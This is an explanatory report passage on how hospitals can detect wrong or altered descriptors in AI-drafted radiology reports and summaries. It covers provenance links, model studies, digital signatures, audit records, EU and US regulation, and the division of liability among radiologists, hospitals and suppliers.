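The simplest safeguard is to link every statement in a summary to the sentence it came from. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a version of this. When a clinician clicks on a sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. For the carotid patient, a doctor who reads "there is noticeable narrowing" could click on it and find "severe" next to "30%".

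Forty-six clinicians and trainees tried the display on invented patient records and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. The researchers did not test whether it helped anyone find errors. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes summarisation software. Participants chose which sentences to check and valued being able to check important or unexpected ones. Readers may not think to check a wrong descriptor that seems plausible, so the software could automatically open the source for descriptors that would change care.

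NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, has already linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original clinical note. It did so after attending physicians flagged more inaccuracies in drafts that began with AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

Parambath and colleagues' system converts each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note, and labels the match "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70. Two sentences that differ only in "left" and "right" can easily score above that. The label shows that the software found a related sentence, but it could appear beside a summary that names the wrong side. The system also shows only one source sentence, so the reader may not see a contradiction elsewhere in the note. A rule that compares the side, the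 numbers and any negation in the two sentences would make the label safer.

Another LLM can compare a report with the patient's record. Schmiesing, Shah and Aghaeepour (2025) describe VeriFact, which splits an AI-written account of a hospital stay into simple statements and checks each against the record. Its verdicts matched the clinicians' settled judgement for up to 92.7% of statements, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%.

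Paschali and colleagues suggest a simpler check that sends a summary to a person when a required severity or location word is missing. This would catch the dropped "severe" in the carotid example. But neither this rule nor a link can expose a word that was already wrong in the source report, because the summary matches the report. The link is still useful in that case because, when the radiologist issues an addendum, a hospital that stored the link can find and replace every summary that used the wrong sentence.

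### Giving the system the signed report and the scan

A system should read the signed report itself, not another system's summary of it. Otherwise the first summary can drop "possible" from "possible metastasis", and the metastasis will appear as certain in every later document. The signed report also shows which word the radiologist approved if a later copy differs, but it doesn't help if the radiologist signed a report that already had the wrong word.

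Detecting that kind of error requires the scan, but a model that has the scan may still rely on the text, like the image-text checkers described earlier. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 chest X-rays with their reports and asked whether each X-ray was abnormal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time. When they replaced the report with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, accuracy fell to 18% for GPT-5 and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

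Replacing the X-ray and keeping the report hardly changed the answers. Both models also scored 83% with the report alone but only 67% and 68% with the X-ray alone, so the report was normally the more reliable source for them. Instructing the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. The researchers swapped whole reports and asked a yes-or-no question, so these rates don't apply directly to one altered word. A single wrong word could be even harder for a model to detect, because the rest of the report would still fit the scan.

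Showing the model the image before the text may help more. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested this with photographs and pictures of odd scenes, none of them medical, paired with false captions. GPT-5.1 scored only 7.9% when it received the image and caption together. The researchers then had it describe the image without seeing the caption and, in a second step, compare its description with the caption. They told it to prefer the description when it was confident, and the score rose to 84.2%.

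The agents in Roy and colleagues' audit also answered from the image first but still abandoned those answers, so committing to an answer early is probably not enough. Lai and Huang's second step included an explicit rule for resolving conflicts, whereas nobody told the agents in the audit that a finding might be false. Much of the benefit came from splitting the task, since GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% even when it saw the caption in both steps.

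The method doesn't suit every model. Qwen3-Instruct scored 77.8% with the image and caption together but 68.0% with the two steps. GPT-5.1 gained much less when a different LLM wrote the false captions, rising from 68% to 85%. A hospital would have to test its own model on its own scans.

### Stopping when the sources conflict

A system that has both the report and a separate reading of the scan needs a rule for what to do when they differ. Relying on the model to flag the difference is risky. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter, 2026) tested four open models on 972 chest X-rays paired with reports that did not match them. The models had to answer whether the evidence supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered "contradicts" for any pair.

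Part of this failure came from not following the instructions, since one model gave an unusable answer in more than 60% of cases. But Qwen2-VL followed the format every time and answered "supports" for at least 99% of the pairs. When the researchers removed the "inconclusive" option for another model, it still answered "contradicts" for no more than 3% of pairs in any group. They concluded that the models were uncertain about the mismatch, rather than detecting a contradiction and not reporting it, so prompting them to be more forthcoming would not help. These were small, older models, and current ones may do better, but the result is a good reason to test this ability before relying on it.

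A safer design compares the report with the scan outside the model that writes the summary. One program extracts the side, size, severity and change over time from the signed report. A separate image model records the same items from the scan without access to the report, and a fixed rule compares the two lists. If they differ on an item that would change care, the software holds the summary and shows a radiologist both versions with their sources. An agent should not book an appointment, update the record or choose the more likely version until the radiologist has decided.

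The hold should apply only to the summary and the agent's actions. The signed report must still reach the clinician at once, because an image model that wrongly contradicts a report of a brain haemorrhage could otherwise delay emergency treatment. Only about a third of the blocks in Eminovic and colleagues' tests were justified, so a hospital should begin with the few descriptors that do the most harm when altered.

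A hospital can reuse the altered reports it prepared for testing its radiologists. It runs them through the summariser or agent and records whether the system repeated, dropped, smoothed or flagged each wrong word. It should run the unaltered versions too, because a system that drops "severe" from a correct report also puts the patient at risk.

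## Keeping signed text intact and deciding who answers for it

A surgeon or summarisation tool that goes back to the signed report relies on it being the text the radiologist approved. A digital signature lets software check this, but it can't show whether the text was correct. The hospital therefore also needs a record of where each word came from and clarity about who is responsible for errors.

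### How a signature reveals a changed word

NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) describes the usual signing method. NEMA is the trade association that publishes DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images and related data. The signing software runs the data through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code called a hash. It then encrypts the hash with the signer's private key, a secret number, and stores the result with the report as the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can decrypt the signature and check whether the result matches the hash of the text they received.

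A toy version with one word shows why this works. Suppose the radiologist signs "stable". Number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26, multiply each by its position in the word and add the results:

19×1 + 20×2 + 1×3 + 2×4 + 12×5 + 5×6 = 160.

The hash is 28, the remainder after dividing by 33. The private key is 7, so the software raises 28 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and stores the remainder, 19, as the signature. The public key is 3, so a reader's software calculates 19³ = 6,859, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 28, which matches the hash of "stable".

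If someone changes the word to "enlarging", the same formula gives 443, and the remainder is 14. The signature still decrypts to 28, so the software raises an alert. To hide the change, the person would need the private key to make a new signature for 14.

With numbers this small, about one word in 33 would match by chance, and anyone could work out the private key. SHA-256, a common hash function, can produce about 10⁷⁷ different hashes. DICOM also accepts the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, but researchers have made pairs of different files that share a hash under each, so a hospital should specify SHA-256 or stronger.

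The signature helps only if software checks it when someone opens the report. The software must also flag a missing signature, because otherwise someone could change a word and delete the signature without being detected. DCMTK, an open-source toolkit for DICOM files, has a setting that rejects unsigned files. The hospital also has to protect the private signing keys. If the reporting system keeps every radiologist's key on a server, an intruder who controls the server can alter a report and sign it again.

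When a report moves to the health record, the receiving software may change the line breaks or file format, which changes the hash even though every word is the same. The hospital can avoid these false alarms by signing the text in an agreed plain form or by linking the displayed copy to the signed original. An outdated report also still has a valid signature. If a radiologist corrects "stable" to "enlarging" in an addendum and the ward's screen shows only the first version, the signature check passes, so the software also has to check for later versions.

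An error already in the text when the radiologist signed it still passes every check. A green tick beside such a report could even make the wrong word more convincing, so the label should read "unchanged since signing", not "verified".

### What to keep, and what the standards provide

When someone finds a wrong word, the department needs to know where it came from. In the table, the nodule has grown, so "enlarging" is correct and "stable" is wrong.

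| AI draft | Signed report | Text on the ward's screen | Where the error arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stable" | "Stable" | "Stable" | In the draft, and the radiologist left it in |
| "Enlarging" | "Stable" | "Stable" | During editing or dictation |
| "Enlarging" | "Enlarging" | "Stable" | After signing, through a fault or tampering |
| "Stable" | "Enlarging" | "Stable" | Probably in transfer: the ward may have received the draft |

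A hospital that keeps only the signed report can't tell the first row from the second. It should keep the draft as the radiologist first saw it, each edit (with its time and author), the signed text, and every later correction. It also needs to record the exact model version and everything the model received as input, such as last year's report.

DICOM has a signature profile for structured reports, which store findings in coded fields. According to NEMA, the profile applies to reports with no more than one "verifying observer", and the signed data must include the study and series identifiers. Moving a signed report to another examination therefore invalidates the signature. A separate profile lets the physician who approves an image sign it, and NEMA describes this signature as a lifetime check that the pixels are the ones the physician saw.

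HL7 FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records between systems, covers more of the report's history. Each diagnostic report has a status, such as "preliminary", "final" or "corrected". A provenance record can list who or what produced each version and from which sources, and can carry a signature. It could therefore show that a particular model drafted the text and a particular radiologist approved it. FHIR also has an audit record of who opened or changed a file, and DICOM defines audit messages for the same purpose.

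A hospital may use none of this, even if its software supports the standards. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024) lets imaging software sign every image it creates but doesn't require it to. Free tools such as DCMTK remove one obstacle to signing, but their availability doesn't show how many hospitals sign reports. The "sign" button in a reporting system may record only a name and a time, without calculating a hash. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule has long required hospitals to log activity in systems that hold electronic health information and to protect that information from improper alteration, but it doesn't specifically require a digital signature on each report.

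The simplest way for a department to test whether its system detects changes to signed reports is to change one word of a signed report in a test copy of the system. If the report opens on the ward's test screen without a warning, nothing is checking the text. The department should then look for the change in the access log, because some logs record only what users do through the normal program and miss changes an administrator makes directly in the database. The log should be kept on a separate system so that someone who can alter a report cannot erase the evidence.

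Article 26 of the EU's amended AI Act requires hospitals to keep the logs generated by a high-risk AI system for at least six months, if the logs are under their control (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a patient with a supposedly stable nodule may not have another scan for a year, by which time a log kept for only six months would be gone. The Act also requires records of events, which could leave out the draft's wording. A better rule is to keep the draft and its history for as long as the report itself, if privacy law allows.

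### What to do when someone finds an altered descriptor

Suppose clinicians at a cancer meeting notice that a report signed last month called a nodule "stable" when it had grown from 6 mm to 9 mm. A radiologist should confirm this on both scans, then phone the treating clinician before writing an addendum, which can sit unread while treatment goes ahead. The addendum should name the error, because a reader given only the new measurement would have to work out which statement to believe. For example, it could say: "The nodule has grown from 6 to 9 mm. The original report wrongly called it stable."

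Somebody should save the draft, the logs and a copy of what the ward saw before anyone changes them. The department has to correct the error wherever it was copied, including summaries, referral letters and the follow-up list, and tell the patient if it affected their care.

Next, the department looks for the same fault in other reports. If a transfer changed the word, software can compare the signed and displayed text of every report. If a person tampered with the report, the security team should examine everything accessed or changed from the account they used. An error that came from the draft is harder to trace, because someone has to check other drafts against the images to find which were wrong.

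If the department reports 200 scans a day and the current model version has been running for 21 days, there are 4,200 reports to consider. Searching for "stable" and "unchanged" in reports on patients with an earlier scan might narrow them to 400, and radiologists could start with patients who are waiting for surgery or a treatment decision. A random sample is a poor substitute for this search, because radiologists could check 300 of the 4,200 reports, find no further errors, and still miss about 40 wrong reports among the rest.

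The department should suspend AI drafting if the same scan produces the same error again, if the search finds more cases, or if nobody can explain an error that could lead to irreversible treatment. One wrong draft is not otherwise enough reason, because every drafting system makes some errors. It may be enough to turn off only the sentence that compares the new scan with the old one. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to turn drafting off, and radiologists should report without drafts often enough to manage when the system is off.

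The AI Act will make some of these steps compulsory for high-risk systems once its rules apply. Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to think a system used as instructed may present a risk must inform the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must suspend its use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the supplier first, then the distributor and the authorities. US rules on medical devices already give a hospital 10 working days to tell both the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The hospital normally reports a serious injury to the manufacturer.

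### What the law asks of suppliers and hospitals

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The company must also enable those people to override the output and to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

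This is a duty to make detection possible, but it sets no target. A radiologist can know about automation bias and still leave "right" in a draft when the nodule is on the left. Article 9 requires suppliers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance. A supplier could choose as its metric the share of altered descriptors that remain after a radiologist has edited the draft, but the article does not require this.

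The European Union's rules for AI in medical devices don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, moved their starting date to 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, gives the previous date as 2 August 2027. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

The high-risk rules may also never apply to some systems that hospitals use. A system already on the market before August 2028 comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but whether a given public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on how it is organised. A private clinic could buy a drafting tool in 2027 and use it for years outside the rules, though few suppliers are likely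 to leave a language model unchanged for that long.

Whether a drafting tool counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Taylor Wessing explains that an AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. A tool that only tidies the radiologist's sentences is harder to classify. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude functions such as user assistance and convenience, unless a failure would endanger health. The cases in this report suggest that drafting falls under that exception, even though a supplier might call it a convenience, because a tool that turns "no haemorrhage" into "haemorrhage" while tidying a sentence plainly endangers the patient.

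The law could change again before 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists a pending reform of medical device law, proposed in December 2025, that would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing says the proposal would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. In its negotiating position, which is not law, the European Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements but also wanted health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

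US device law focuses on the product. Software that analyses a medical image is generally a device, but software that works only from text can fall outside the definition if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that drafts from the scan may therefore face different rules from one that drafts an impression from written findings, even though both can write "stable" by mistake.

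For devices that can connect to the internet, federal law requires the manufacturer to provide updates and patches, and to give the FDA a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance, which matters for AI models that change often. The security requirements help keep intruders out of the drafting tool, but they don't make a radiologist more likely to notice a wrong word, and the FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine.

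Professional guidance partly fills that gap. Under the American College of Radiology's practice parameter on communicating imaging findings, the interpreting physician should authenticate the final report and proofread it for deleted words and conflicting statements. This standard dates from when radiologists dictated their reports, so the errors were in their own account of the scan. An AI draft can describe the wrong lung without containing any conflicting statements, so local policy for AI drafts should also require the radiologist to compare the important descriptors with the images.

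### How mock jurors judged a radiologist who overruled the AI

Courts have had little chance to decide how these duties apply to AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most US malpractice cases settle out of court and that the rest take years. Michael Bernstein and colleagues therefore presented a hypothetical case to 282 adults online and published the results in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

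A 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke has a head CT scan in an emergency department. The AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the missed bleed and causes irreversible brain damage. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of this case. In one, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the AI result. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without AI and then again with the AI result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times.

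According to AJMC, participants were told that a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". They then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist had met that duty. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single read and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double read (*p* = 0.0002).

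The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 33, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Penn State describes the single-read group as "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient, but the figures work out to 41%. The double read added both an opinion formed before the AI result and a second look at the scan, and the study can't separate their effects. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as passive deference to the AI. That explanation fits this case poorly, because the radiologist who read once had rejected the AI's finding.

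The participants also read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and decide together. More importantly for altered descriptors, the radiologist in this case overruled a correct AI, while a radiologist who signs a wrong "stable" has agreed with an incorrect one. AJMC notes that nobody knows whether a double read would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

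The same team's earlier work suggests that jurors may be more forgiving in that situation. Participants given the same case were less likely to hold the radiologist liable for a missed bleed if the AI had missed it too. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, telling participants the AI's error rates made them less harsh towards a radiologist who had missed what the AI found.

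Together, these results give radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who thinks that way may leave a doubtful "mild" in the draft because changing it feels riskier. Stored drafts could add to that reluctance, but they also show when the radiologist corrected the AI. Without them, the hospital can't show that an error began in the software.

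### Should the signature carry the whole duty of detection?

The argument for holding the signing radiologist fully responsible is that other clinicians rely on the signature. A surgeon who reads "left kidney" can't check the scan and needs one qualified person to have done so. If the signature meant only that a radiologist had looked over a machine's text, the surgeon would have to get the scan checked again or risk acting on an error. The radiologist is also the last person who has the report and the images side by side. If the supplier, the hospital and the radiologist shared the duty, each could assume that another had checked.

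Courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI, according to *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which reviewed the position in the UK and Ireland in 2020.

The argument against it is that people can't reliably do what this duty requires. If a department signs 200 reports a day from AI drafts, 1% of those drafts contain an altered descriptor, and its radiologists catch three in four of the alterations, the department will sign about 180 wrong reports a year. Full liability would identify someone to blame for each one, but it wouldn't raise the detection rate unless the radiologists had been missing errors through carelessness. In the experiments described earlier, careful, experienced readers missed errors too, and they missed a larger share when errors were rare.

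The radiologist also controls few of the conditions. The hospital decides how many scans there are to report in an hour, and the supplier determines how often the draft is wrong and whether the screen shows the earlier measurement beside the word "stable". If neither faces any consequences when a wrong word gets through, they have less reason to spend money on preventing it. The legal test given to the mock jurors requires the care that radiologists ordinarily use, so if a department's own tests show that most of its radiologists miss a certain kind of alteration, it is hard to call one who missed it careless. The department's decision to keep using the drafts is easier to question.

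The stronger position divides responsibility among the radiologist, the hospital and the supplier. The radiologist should answer for checking descriptors that would change care against the images, because nobody else can do it when the report is signed. The hospital should answer for allowing enough time for that check, testing its readers with planted alterations and acting on the results. The supplier should answer for how often its drafts get each kind of descriptor wrong and for warning customers before a new version changes that rate. The AI Act already divides the work roughly like this, although it doesn't settle who compensates the patient.

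A new EU directive on product liability will make claims against suppliers easier. It treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective drafting tool can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient will still have to show that the tool was defective, and the supplier will probably reply that the tool only produces drafts for a radiologist to correct. The hospital should prepare for that argument by using its contract to require the supplier to disclose error rates for each kind of descriptor, give notice of model changes and help trace affected reports.
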